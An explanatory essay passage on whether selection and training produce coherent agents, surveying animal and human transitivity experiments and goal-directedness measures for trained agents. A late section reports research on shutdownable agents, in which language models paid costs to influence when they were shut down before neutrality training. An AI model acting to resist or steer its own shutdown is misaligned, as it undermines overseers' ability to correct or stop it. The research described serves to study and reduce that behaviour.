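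In both versions, the winning policy maximises the expected value of some function of wealth. But a bettor who only knows the rule "stake a fifth" does as well as one who calculates expected logarithms. The bet also puts no selection pressure on her other choices, so she could have cyclic preferences over fruit and bet just as well.

### Which traders survive

In a market, people also decide how much to save, and this changes what selection acts on. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied economies with complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event, such as a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains on Tuesday and the wheat crop fails. They proved that whether a consumer survives or vanishes in the long run depends on her beliefs and her discount factor, which measures her patience, but not on her attitude to risk.

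This happens because each trader buys fewer claims on events she considers unlikely. If her beliefs are wrong, she will generally have bought too few claims on the events that actually happen. Her appetite for risk affects how fast her consumption shrinks towards zero, but not whether it does.

A trader who believes the 60% coin is fair loses ground to an equally patient trader who knows the odds, at a rate of about 2% per toss. Greater patience can make up for this. If she discounts the future by 1% per toss and he discounts it by 4%, she survives and his share of the wealth shrinks toward zero, because his faster spending outweighs what he gains from knowing the odds.

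All else equal, the market selects for traders who learn by Bayes' rule and whose initial beliefs don't exclude the truth. Among these, it favours those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate. Blume and Easley later showed that the known conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient. When markets are incomplete, as real ones are, attitudes to risk can matter again, and the claim that markets select for accurate beliefs fails.

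These results support coherence less than they might seem to, because every consumer in the model maximises expected utility from the start. The model can only compare one kind of maximiser with another, so it cannot show that an agent without a utility function would be driven out.

### Foragers that choose in circles

Biologists have asked whether selection produces consistent choices at all. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, showed that an animal that maximises its rate of food gain can violate transitivity when a food on offer may soon disappear or a better one may soon return.

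In a simplified example, a bird comes across two kinds of prey every ten minutes, and each will escape unless the bird starts on it in time.

| Prey | Energy | Time to eat | Escapes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moth | 10 | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Beetle | 6 | 3 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Snail | 4 | 1 minute | 4 minutes |

If the bird is offered a moth and a snail, it should eat the snail first, because it can still catch the moth afterward. Offered a snail and a beetle, it should eat the beetle first, because the snail will still be there three minutes later. Offered a moth and a beetle, it can have only one, and it should take the moth. So it picks the snail over the moth, the moth over the beetle, and the beetle over the snail. This is the same cycle as the fruit shopper's, but every choice gets the bird as much food as possible.

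The money pump that ruined the shopper won't work on this bird. If a trader offers it dead prey, which can't escape, the bird will prefer the moth to the beetle and the beetle to the snail, so it will refuse to complete the cycle by trading the moth for the snail.

Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) quotes a reply from the economist Herbert Gintis, who called the result neither anomalous nor surprising. In his view, the choices seem intransitive only because there are really more than three options, and the modeller has left out the chances of each food appearing or disappearing. This is correct for the bird. "Snail, then moth" yields 14 units of energy and "moth alone" yields 10, and a single ranking by energy explains all its choices if we describe the options this way.

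Describing the options more finely is risky because it can make any behaviour look coherent, as with the shopper who never faces the same apple twice. The redescription is useful here because it gives us a new prediction to test, which is that the bird should start with the beetle if the moth stays for four minutes instead of two. Tanya Latty, a behavioural ecologist quoted in the same article, suggested a similar experiment in which animals would learn to forage for items with different chances of disappearing and reappearing.

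A food can also affect an animal's choices without being eaten. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) models animals whose expectations about the future depend on all the available food, including food they don't choose. A poor but reliable food can insure against a run of bad luck. An animal that knows this food will still be there tomorrow can take the risk of choosing a richer, less certain one today, but if the poor food is gone, it may do better to play safe. Because the unchosen food changes the value of the gamble, a fixed value for each food cannot describe the animal's choices, even if its energy reserves are the same each time it chooses.

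Differences in reserves cause another problem for experiments. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, give the example of a woman who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Nobody would call her irrational, because she is less hungry each time. Experimenters can tell people what the options are, but an animal has to learn by trying them, and the food it eats while learning may change its reserves.

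Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested this on European starlings. The birds chose between a larger amount of food after a longer delay and a smaller amount after a shorter one. A third, worse option, called a decoy, was also present in training and some of the tests. Earlier researchers had found that decoys change preferences between the other options, and took this as a sign of irrationality. But one of the two decoys in this experiment provided more food over a session, so the birds trained with it were better fed.

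When the experimenters removed the decoys and fed the birds the extra food directly, the birds' preferences shifted in the same way. When they kept the decoys and equalised the total food, they detected no shift (p = 0.68). That group had only six birds, so a small decoy effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, the experiment gives good reason to distrust reports of animal irrationality in which the animals were not equally hungry.

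Describing the options more fully will not remove every violation. *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, by Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, reports three experiments with people on a way of choosing that produces intransitive preferences but improves accuracy when noise in the brain corrupts the decision. A chooser without noise would do better with consistent values, but a noisy one may do best with a rule that sometimes makes its preferences cyclic. Selection could therefore favour the rule even though the cycles themselves bring no benefit.

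Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, also argue that selection acts on how much a whole rule contributes to reproductive success, not on whether each decision it produces is good. As a side effect, a rule that works well in a forest can lead an animal to make decisions that look foolish in a laboratory.

### What selection theorems are meant to prove

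The argument from competition also assumes that selection pushes consistently in one direction. *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (Birch, 2015) describes a long-standing split in biology. Many biologists treat organisms as if they were trying to maximise their fitness, but the idea that selection maximises fitness has a bad reputation in population genetics.

Fitness can be intransitive. If strain A outgrows strain C by 5% and B outgrows C by 3%, we might expect A to outgrow B by 2%. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* compares such predictions with measurements and finds deviations typically around ±20% in several combinations of strains. These deviations arise because a strain's success depends on which others are present and how common they are. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* describes an extreme case, in which yeast cells infected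 with a "killer" virus evolved into populations less fit than their ancestors, even though each step was an improvement on the one before.

Wentworth, who argued earlier that gaps in preferences tend to close, has proposed a research programme to find out what kind of agent selection produces, and under what conditions. He calls a result a selection theorem if it describes the kind of agent that evolution, training or economic competition will favour across a broad class of environments. The kind of agent includes what sort of object its goals are, what its beliefs are about, and how the two are connected. Utility functions are one candidate for the goals, but he doubts they are quite right.

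*Some Existing Selection Theorems* collects results that fit this framework, most of which deal with selection only implicitly. For example, the Kelly criterion identifies bettors who do better than all others in the long run, but we have to infer that they will take over. Similarly, theorems about dominated strategies can establish that one strategy beats another, but we still have to show that the process in question generates both strategies and favors the better one.

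Wentworth thinks the present theorems rest on implicit assumptions that don't hold for real agents, especially humans. Many of them assume that the agent has no internal state, so it can't remember what it has turned down. An agent with internal state would naturally be something like the pizza-sharing pair, which has several utility functions and makes only changes that lower none of them. He hopes that better theorems will merge into a few fundamental ones, or even one. Shah considers the project plausible as long as the theorems assume something beyond coherence, such as a resource like money that the agent wants only for what it can buy.

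That assumption also matters for exploitation. The bird with the moth and the snail loses nothing by its cycle because its choices all serve one goal, gaining energy. An agent wastes resources only if there is something it would rather have more of, and a theorem that predicts coherence from selection has to specify what that is. No such general theorem exists yet, so the best evidence about what selection produces comes from existing creatures.

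### What animals choose

In autumn 1997, twelve wild grey jays in Ontario's Algonquin Provincial Park made 50 choices between each pair of three options. Option A was one raisin 28 cm inside a wire tube, option B was two raisins at 42 cm, and option C was three at 56 cm. The jays presumably felt less safe the further in they had to go.

On average, the jays chose A over B 71% of the time and B over C 82% of the time. If they had weighed each option on its own, they should have chosen A over C at least 82% of the time, allowing for errors. They did so only 48% of the time, and five of the twelve chose C more often than A. Perhaps one extra raisin wasn't worth the added danger, but two were. Hunger is probably not the reason, because the jays were carrying the raisins off to store for winter.

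Honeybees have produced similar results. In 1994, Sharoni Shafir reported cyclic preferences in some bees that chose between artificial flowers with different amounts of nectar at different depths. Bateson et al. (2002) list both the jays and the bees as violating strong and weak stochastic transitivity. The weak version requires that if an animal usually picks A over B and B over C, it picks A over C at least half the time. The strong version requires it to pick A over C at least as often as it picks A over B, and at least as often as it picks B over C.

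Other species are more consistent. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism* (2011), Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered a slime mould, a single cell with no neurons, foods that differed in quality and in exposure to light, which it avoids. Its choices between pairs of foods fitted a ranking. But adding a poor third food made it more likely to choose one of the original two over the other, so a fixed value for each food does not explain its behaviour.

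*Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* reports a test in which 40 female fish each compared three males in pairs. Thirty-six had transitive preferences. If the fish had chosen at random, about 30 would have appeared transitive, and the probability of 36 or more would have been 1.6%. This is evidence of consistency, but a test this small cannot show much of it.

The cichlid results also give a rough estimate of the error rate e in the earlier model, in which an agent has a ranking and reverses each preference with probability e. The model produces a cycle among three items with probability e(1 − e), which matches the 10% of females that had cycles when e is about 11%. With only 40 fish, any error rate from 3% to 39% is compatible with the result. At 11%, an agent comparing ten items would have an average of 12 cyclic sets of three out of 120, compared with 30 for an agent that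 chose by coin toss.

A test with more items is much harder to pass by chance. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* compared male flies' choices among females of different genetic strains with 100,000 random rearrangements of the same choices. According to *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, which surveys this work, the males' choices ranked ten strains in a single transitive order. Under the coin-tossing prior, that would happen about once in 10 million tries. The order describes a population of flies, though, and individual males might have been less consistent.

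*Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* also found no violations of transitivity when mice chose between rewards that differed in volume or in probability. But each experiment varied only one of these, so the mice never had to trade one attribute against another, as the jays and the bees did. A mouse that can tell more water from less seems unlikely to choose in a cycle when only the amount of water varies.

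Experiments on the nematode *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, have given opposite results. In the bacterial-food experiment, the worms chose as if they were maximising utility. This was a stricter test than transitivity between pairs because it took account of amounts as well as kinds of food. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms preferred the first of three odours to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The researchers ruled out the possibility that each worm was consistent and the cycle appeared only when different worms' preferences were combined, as can happen with votes. They traced the effect to the way one odour alters the response to another within a single sensory neuron.

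These results are compatible. The researchers found their cycle by searching many combinations of odours for signs of intransitivity and then adjusting the doses until the cycle was robust. This shows that the worm's preferences contain a cycle, but gives little idea of how often a worm in the soil would encounter one.

Monkeys come closest to the economist's ideal of consistent choice. In 2017, Alexandre Pastor-Bernier and colleagues gave rhesus monkeys repeated choices between bundles of two liquids, such as a lot of one juice and a little of another. The monkeys traded one liquid for the other at steady rates, and their choices were transitive and stayed consistent when the number of options changed. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that consistency depends on how much the outcome matters to the animal. Monkeys chose between pairs of foods such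 as apple, sweet potato and white bread. One well-fed monkey, Ada, produced several cycles, while hungrier monkeys chose more consistently. We would expect this if errors become more common as the options get closer in value.

### Whether people have cyclic preferences

The best-known evidence against transitivity in human preferences is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. With each step, the prize fell by 25 cents and the chance of winning rose by 1 in 24. Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a circle, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay.

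Many participants chose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours, but chose the better odds when comparing the two extremes. Like the jays, they ignored a difference in one attribute unless it was large. Tversky had picked eight participants out of 18 because they showed signs of this pattern in a first session, so his experiment showed that such people exist, but not that they are typical.

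Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged this reading in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They pointed out that a person can have a perfectly good ranking at every moment and still appear to have a cycle if the ranking changes. Suppose someone spends a third of her time with each of these rankings:

- apple, pear, quince
- pear, quince, apple
- quince, apple, pear

She will choose the apple over the pear, the pear over the quince, and the quince over the apple, each two thirds of the time. Her usual choices form a cycle, even though her preferences are never cyclic.

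Changing rankings can explain a cycle only if its three percentages add up to no more than 200, because any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues applied conditions of this kind to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that many of the results were consistent with transitive preferences. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites their work for the view that violations are relatively rare.

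We can apply the same limit to the jays. Their average percentages for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 205, which is only slightly above the limit of 200 and could easily be chance. Eight of the twelve birds were above 200, but most of them only by small amounts, so most of the jays may only have been changing their minds. The clearest exception chose A over B 78% of the time, B over C every time, and C over A 52% of the time, and this total of 230 is difficult to explain by changing rankings alone.

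But passing this test is weak evidence of coherence. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice scores 150 and passes easily. The test allows people to switch between rankings, which is reasonable for a psychologist asking whether people ever hold cyclic preferences. But an agent whose ranking keeps changing can be as hard to predict as one with no ranking.

Later experiments have not settled the matter. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, asked people to choose between states of health, allowed for the possibility of errors, and found neither substantial nor systematic violations. David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna did find some, using lotteries built to tempt people into cycles. For example, take three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

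- $2, $4 or $9
- $1, $6 or $8
- $3, $5 or $7

The first lottery pays more than the second five times out of nine, the second pays more than the third five times out of nine, and the third pays more than the first five times out of nine. Anyone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* reports Butler and Pogrebna's conclusion that the cycles they observed reflected intransitive preferences, and not just errors in acting on transitive ones. All three lotteries in this example are worth $5 on average, so the cycle loses no money on average unless someone charges for each swap.

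Economists also use a test that doesn't require people to face the same pair twice. If you buy one basket of goods when you could have afforded another, you reveal that you like the first at least as much. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids chains of such choices that lead back to their starting point and include at least one strict preference. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, which applies the test to moral dilemmas, a person who judges 21 scenarios can commit up to 152 violations, because each new choice can conflict with many earlier ones.

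The largest well-known experiment of this kind is *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), by Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv and colleagues. Nearly 1,200 members of a Dutch household panel each divided money between two accounts 25 times, knowing that a coin toss would decide which account paid out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed each time.

The experimenters scored each person by how much her budgets would have to shrink to remove every inconsistency in her choices. If someone spends $10 on a basket when her other choices reveal that she likes a $9 basket at least as much, she has wasted 10%, and her score can be no higher than 0.9. The average score was about 0.88. So most people were inconsistent by the strict standard, but their inconsistencies were fairly small.

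An increase of one standard deviation in the score was also associated with 15–19% more household wealth, and the link held after Choi and colleagues controlled for income, education and several other factors. This is not enough to show market selection, because the experiment does not show that consistent choices made anyone rich. Careful people may both save more and take more care in experiments. The score also measures something narrower than good sense, since someone who puts all her money in the first account every time gets a perfect 1.

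A later experiment gives better evidence about causes, although in the other direction, from schooling to consistency. Hyuncheol Bryant Kim, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *The role of education interventions in improving economic rationality*, followed girls in Malawi, some of whom had been randomly offered financial support to stay in school. Four years later, those offered it had more schooling and made more consistent choices on a similar test. People therefore learn some of their consistency, and natural selection alone cannot explain how much of it they have.

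### Evolved creatures as a sample of minds

By a strict standard, almost no evolved creatures are coherent. Jays, bees, worms, monkeys and people all violate some requirement when tested hard enough. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (2017) adds hummingbirds and amoebas, and distinguishes economic rationality from a biological kind that such creatures may still satisfy. But in most of these experiments, a single ranking with some errors predicts choices much better than chance, so evolved creatures are very unlike the typical agent under the uniform prior.

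These organisms are not a random sample of possible minds, though. They all descend from a common ancestor, so a worm and a monkey are not independent draws. The slime mould ranked its options without a nervous system, which suggests that consistent choice does not depend on one inherited brain design. But like all the others, it comes from a lineage that had to find food.

The experiments are also a selective sample. Most of them involve food or mates, where inconsistent choices have left animals with fewer offspring for millions of years. We know much less about whether a cichlid has consistent preferences over things that never affected its ancestors. Researchers looking for cycles also tend to choose options that produce them, as Tversky and the worm researchers did, so the published violations may overstate how often creatures choose inconsistently in ordinary life.

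Evidence from animals is therefore most useful for predicting minds that come from a similar process, in which many variants compete for a scarce resource and gain or lose it through repeated choices. An automated trader that survives by making money fits this description quite well, at least when it trades. A program trained to imitate text fits it badly, because nothing in its training takes resources away from a program with cyclic preferences. Experiments on trained systems can test whether training can have the same effect as selection in such cases.

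## Experiments with small trained agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that actions that led to higher reward become more likely. The algorithm favours a high total reward on the training tasks, and favours consistent choices only where inconsistency lowers that total. Suppose a world has ten states with four actions in each, and the agent visits only eight of the states in training. The other two states allow 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of actions, and all 16 earn the same reward in training.

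Training does not fully determine an agent's goals. A proof in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) relies on the fact that swapping the rewards of states the agent never reached in training gives a new goal that fits the training equally well. So an agent that learned to choose apples over pears could have cyclic preferences once quinces are introduced, choosing pears over quinces and quinces over apples.

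The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward need not become the agent's goal either. Reward strengthens whichever computations led to it, and these may not refer to reward at all. The cleaning robot may end up with its two-line table of rules, which doesn't represent reward. Some agents might still come to pursue reward itself, but an observer can't determine an agent's goal from its reward function alone. A useful measure of coherence for trained agents therefore has to work when the goal is unknown.

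### Comparing best policies with random ones

Xu and Rivera proposed a measure of this kind in 2024, in a project mentored by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. They compare three ways of drawing a policy:

- Uniform: every policy is equally likely.
- Random rewards: every transition gets a random reward between −1 and 1, and we take a policy that is best for those rewards.
- Sparse random rewards: only some transitions, picked at random, get a reward, and we again take a best policy.

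A policy's coherence is its probability under one of the reward-based draws divided by its probability under the uniform draw. Xu and Rivera call this ratio goal-directedness. We can also divide the policy's probability under the sparse draw by its probability under the dense draw to see whether it serves goals that concern only a few transitions.

A world with two rooms, A and B, shows how this works. In each room, the agent can stay or move to the other. To keep the example simple, we put random rewards on the rooms instead of the transitions. The best policy is then to go to the room with the higher reward and stay there.

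| Policy | Uniform draw | Random rewards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A and stay there | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Go to B and stay there | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Stay in whichever room you start in | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep changing rooms | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The ratio is informative because it depends on how often a random reward makes a policy best, not on whether some reward does.

The ratio is hard to estimate directly in larger worlds. Ten states with four actions each allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies, and any particular one will rarely be best for a random reward. Xu and Rivera therefore train a classifier. They toss a fair coin to decide whether to draw a policy π from the reward-based scheme or the uniform one, and the classifier estimates the probability c that π came from the reward-based scheme. By Bayes' rule,

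c = ½P(π | reward) / [½P(π | reward) + ½P(π | uniform)].

The halves cancel. The probability of the uniform scheme, 1 − c, has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other gives

c / (1 − c) = P(π | reward) / P(π | uniform),

which is the coherence ratio. If the classifier is 80% confident that a policy came from the reward-based scheme, the policy's coherence is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the two-room world, a perfect classifier would give "go to A and stay there" a probability of two thirds, and so a coherence of 2.

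Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 deterministic worlds, each with ten states and four actions, one of which always left the agent where it was. They used a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward counted 10% less for each step it was delayed. In half of the worlds they computed an optimal policy for sparse random rewards, and in the other half they picked actions at random. They gave the classifiers various features of each policy, but not the rewards.

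The best single predictor was how often the policy stayed put, which random policies did more. Policies that were best for some reward tended to reach states with more exits. The next most useful features were the number of exits and the time a policy took to settle into a loop. Combining features improved accuracy by only one to four percentage points, and a neural network did no better than logistic regression, a much simpler method.

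It makes sense that staying put is informative, because a policy that is optimal for some reward stays put only where doing so maximizes its total discounted reward. Collecting a reward of 0.9 on every step is worth 9 in total at this discount, so an agent may do better by passing through several low-reward states to reach it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a related tendency of optimal agents to avoid states that lead only back to themselves, because entering one gives up every other option. Turner and colleagues built theorems about power on this tendency.

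The classifiers could not reliably tell sparse rewards from dense ones. This may be because the sparse rewards were not very sparse. The number of rewarded transitions was equally likely to be anything from 1 to 40, the total number of transitions, so on average about half the transitions had a reward. In the two-room world, no classifier could distinguish the two schemes, because a reward on a single room produces the same two policies with the same probabilities as dense rewards do.

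The measure also depends on the structure of the world. When Xu and Rivera made each action lead to a random mixture of states, the best policies for 10,000 random rewards were spread almost evenly over the possible policies. The most common one appeared only one to three times. Every action leads to much the same future, so the agent can take whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Since that reward is random, the best policy looks random too, and nearly every policy has a coherence close to 1.

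### A taxi and a language model

Xu and Rivera next tried Taxi, a standard test game in which a taxi must pick up a passenger and drop them off at the right place. They could no longer calculate the best policies, so they trained 50 policies on sparse random rewards and 50 on dense ones. The classifiers learned to separate the two groups well, but it was harder to test whether they had learned anything about coherence.

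Xu and Rivera took policies trained on the game's normal reward, found the states in which the taxi stayed put, and randomly replaced about half of those actions with ones that moved it. A classifier trained to separate reward-based policies from uniform ones rated the altered policies as more coherent than the originals. Random changes are unlikely to make a policy more coherent, so the classifier was probably responding to how often the taxi stayed put. Xu and Rivera call these tests inconclusive.

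Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023, on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others from one random token per text. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart by their internal activations. When tested on copies fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems, it correctly ranked those trained on one token per text as sparsest, followed by those trained on ten and then those trained on all of them.

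This result shows that a model's activations contain traces of how it was trained, but not that any of the copies pursued a goal. Learning to predict one random word is also quite different from learning to reach a distant reward, which was the original reason for using sparse rewards.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how well the hypothesis that an agent pursues a goal predicts its choices, compared with guessing at random. In the paper's example, cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1.

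The first step is to work out what a mouse with this goal would do at each level of competence. MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that still achieves a given expected utility, so that they assume as little as possible beyond the goal. For a single choice, this policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the mouse picks at random, and as β grows it heads for the cheese more reliably. The score for a single choice is

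max over β of E[log π_β(action taken)] − log(1/number of actions).

At β = log 2, the predicted mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, like the real one. The average log probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Over a series of choices, the scores add up like evidence. After 20 trials, the evidence that the first mouse is pursuing cheese rather than moving at random will typically be about 47 to 1. For the perfect mouse, it will be about a million to 1.

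A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. This mouse and the one that always seeks the cheese are the mirror pair from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. MacDermott and colleagues accept the equal scores because they think such consistent failure is no accident, and they note that a change of sign would distinguish the two mice.

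When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search for the utility function that gives the highest score. They have to limit what the utility function can depend on. If it can depend on the agent's own actions, every policy that doesn't randomise gets the maximum score, just as every such policy maximises some reward on transitions. They therefore think there would be little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces.

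They tested the measure on a 4 × 10 grid in which an agent tries to reach a corner without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero, both for the true goal and for the best-fitting one. They then made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell, since more policies now achieved it well. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true goal did.

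The two measures can disagree. A policy that is the only optimal one for a single peculiar goal gets the maximum score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, provided that goal is among those they consider. It will still have a low sampling ratio if hardly any random reward makes it optimal. Both measures depend on where the agent has been tested. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the world.

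### Training an agent to have gaps in its preferences

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, deliberately trained agents to violate completeness, one of the coherence requirements. They wanted agents that have no preference about when people shut them down, since such agents should have no reason to resist. An agent of this kind has preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers a short run with two coins to a short run with one, but has no preference between either of these and a long run. This is the same pattern as the Fabergé egg with a dollar, the egg alone and the wedding album, so no utility function fits it.

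Here, an agent prefers one run to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. In one of the grids, the agent collects coins for four steps and then the run ends, unless it has stepped on a button that adds four more steps. The agent plays a series of runs in the same grid and cannot remember the earlier ones. For collecting a coin worth c in run i, it receives

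λ^(N − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how many earlier runs in the series had the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and the first two runs were short. Choosing a short third run multiplies the reward by 0.9, while choosing a long one multiplies it by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A long run gives the agent time to reach better coins, but dividing by m removes that advantage. The agent would do well to alternate between lengths, but it can't remember which it chose last, so its best option is to choose a length at random, with equal probabilities, and then collect as much as possible in a run of that length. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest expected reward over a series of two or more runs does this.

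So the same agent maximises expected reward over the series and has incomplete preferences over single runs. Whether we call it coherent depends on whether we count the series or the single runs as outcomes. In the experiments, simple agents learned to behave roughly this way in nine small grids, and they needed few extra runs to learn to collect coins effectively.

Those agents learned each grid separately, so the experiments couldn't show whether the gaps would carry over to new choices. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested this with neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained agents on 976 grids of up to 5 × 5 squares, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new grids. They also fine-tuned a language model on 400 written descriptions of such grids, each with five courses of action.

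| System | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO agent | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C agent | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, which is 1 if the agent chooses two lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. A split of 62% to 38% gives 0.96, and a split of 79% to 21% gives 0.75. The PPO and A2C agents were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained on the coins alone, perhaps because choosing at random made them less likely to overfit to the training grids.

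These usefulness scores somewhat overstate how well the agents do because, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes, they are relative to the run length the agent chooses. In one of Cullen and colleagues' grids, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run and a coin worth 4 in a long one. A perfectly useful and neutral agent collects 3 on average, while an ordinary agent that always presses the button collects 4.

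A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* used two newer language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cullen and colleagues put them in a new kind of situation, in which a model could pay a cost to influence when shutdown happened. Before training, Qwen paid with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with one of 0.42. Training roughly halved both, to 0.30 and 0.23. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on almost none afterwards.

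In theory, a neutral agent should never give anything up to change when it is shut down, so a probability of 0.30 is still far too high. The models may have learned to choose at random between lengths and kept doing so when they should have refused to give anything up. Still, the gaps in their preferences partly carried over to choices they had not trained on. This carryover is useful evidence that training can produce incomplete preferences, but it does not test Wentworth and Lorell's claim that agents have an incentive to close such gaps. Their claim is about agents with ordinary incentives, whereas the researchers rewarded these models for having gaps.

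### Models that do not anticipate their own choices

Training can also remove an inconsistency that nobody intended. One way to get an agent from a predictive model is to have it predict the next action in a run that will succeed, carry out that action, and repeat. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, show that such an agent can fail to take its own later choices into account. ("Autoregressive" means that the model produces one step at a time, each based on the steps before it.)

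In their example, a runner in a mountain race can take a ridge path or a forest path, each of which forks. On the ridge, one branch leads quickly to the finish and the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, both branches lead to the finish, but more slowly. A fast finish always counts as success, while a slow one counts three times out of four. The model learned from runners who made every choice at random, so half of the ridge runners in its training data succeeded, compared with three quarters of the forest runners. If we ask the model for a successful run, it therefore takes the ridge with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75) = 40%.

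But this underrates the ridge. At the second fork, the model will again predict the next action in a successful run, and no successful run goes into the chasm. The model would therefore always finish if it took the ridge, but it makes its first choice as if it would choose at random later.

Karwowski and Douglas study retraining the model on its own runs. Every run on the ridge succeeds, so one round of retraining raises the model's probability of taking the ridge to 47%. The probability reaches 54% after two rounds and 92% after ten, because each round multiplies the odds in favour of the ridge by 4/3. They prove that retraining never lowers the expected reward and that the incoherence disappears in the limit. If the original model gave every action some probability, the final policy is also optimal. In worlds without chance, retraining produces the same policies as asking the original model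 for success with increasing weight on reward.

Karwowski and Douglas define incoherence as the difference between an agent's policy and the policy that would be best given the agent's own future success rates. A coherent agent can still fail to do well. For example, a runner who would jump into the chasm if she were on the ridge is right to always choose the forest. Her choices are consistent, though she would do better if she took the ridge and then the right branch.

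If these results extend to large models, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs should make it better at anticipating its own later steps than training on other people's text alone would. Karwowski and Douglas tested only toy worlds and suggest trying a game such as chess next. They also point to experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which deep reinforcement learning tended to succeed when the actions that look best under random play are in fact best. The mountain race is the opposite case, because the forest looks better under random play.

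### What competence implies about an agent's beliefs

An agent that is good at many tasks must also have learned a lot about its world, even if its preferences are inconsistent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this claim for agents that can take on many different goals. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent is competent if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who has access to the agent's policy can then estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

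√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two goals that cannot both be met. For example, the cleaning robot has a 0.8 chance of staying charged while it cleans. An observer could offer it the goal of staying charged on at most r of its next 100 attempts, or the goal of staying charged on more than r. A robot that knows the odds will pursue the second goal when r is low and switch to the first when r reaches about 80. The observer can see the switch if the two goals require different first actions.

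If the robot achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, the error for this transition is at most 0.06. The limit is about the same for a robot that achieves only 10% of the best possible rate on goals of up to 1,001 steps. An agent with long goals therefore needs accurate knowledge of the probabilities even if it usually fails. An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need to know any of them.

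Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. The original proof requires the agent to see the full state of its world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it.

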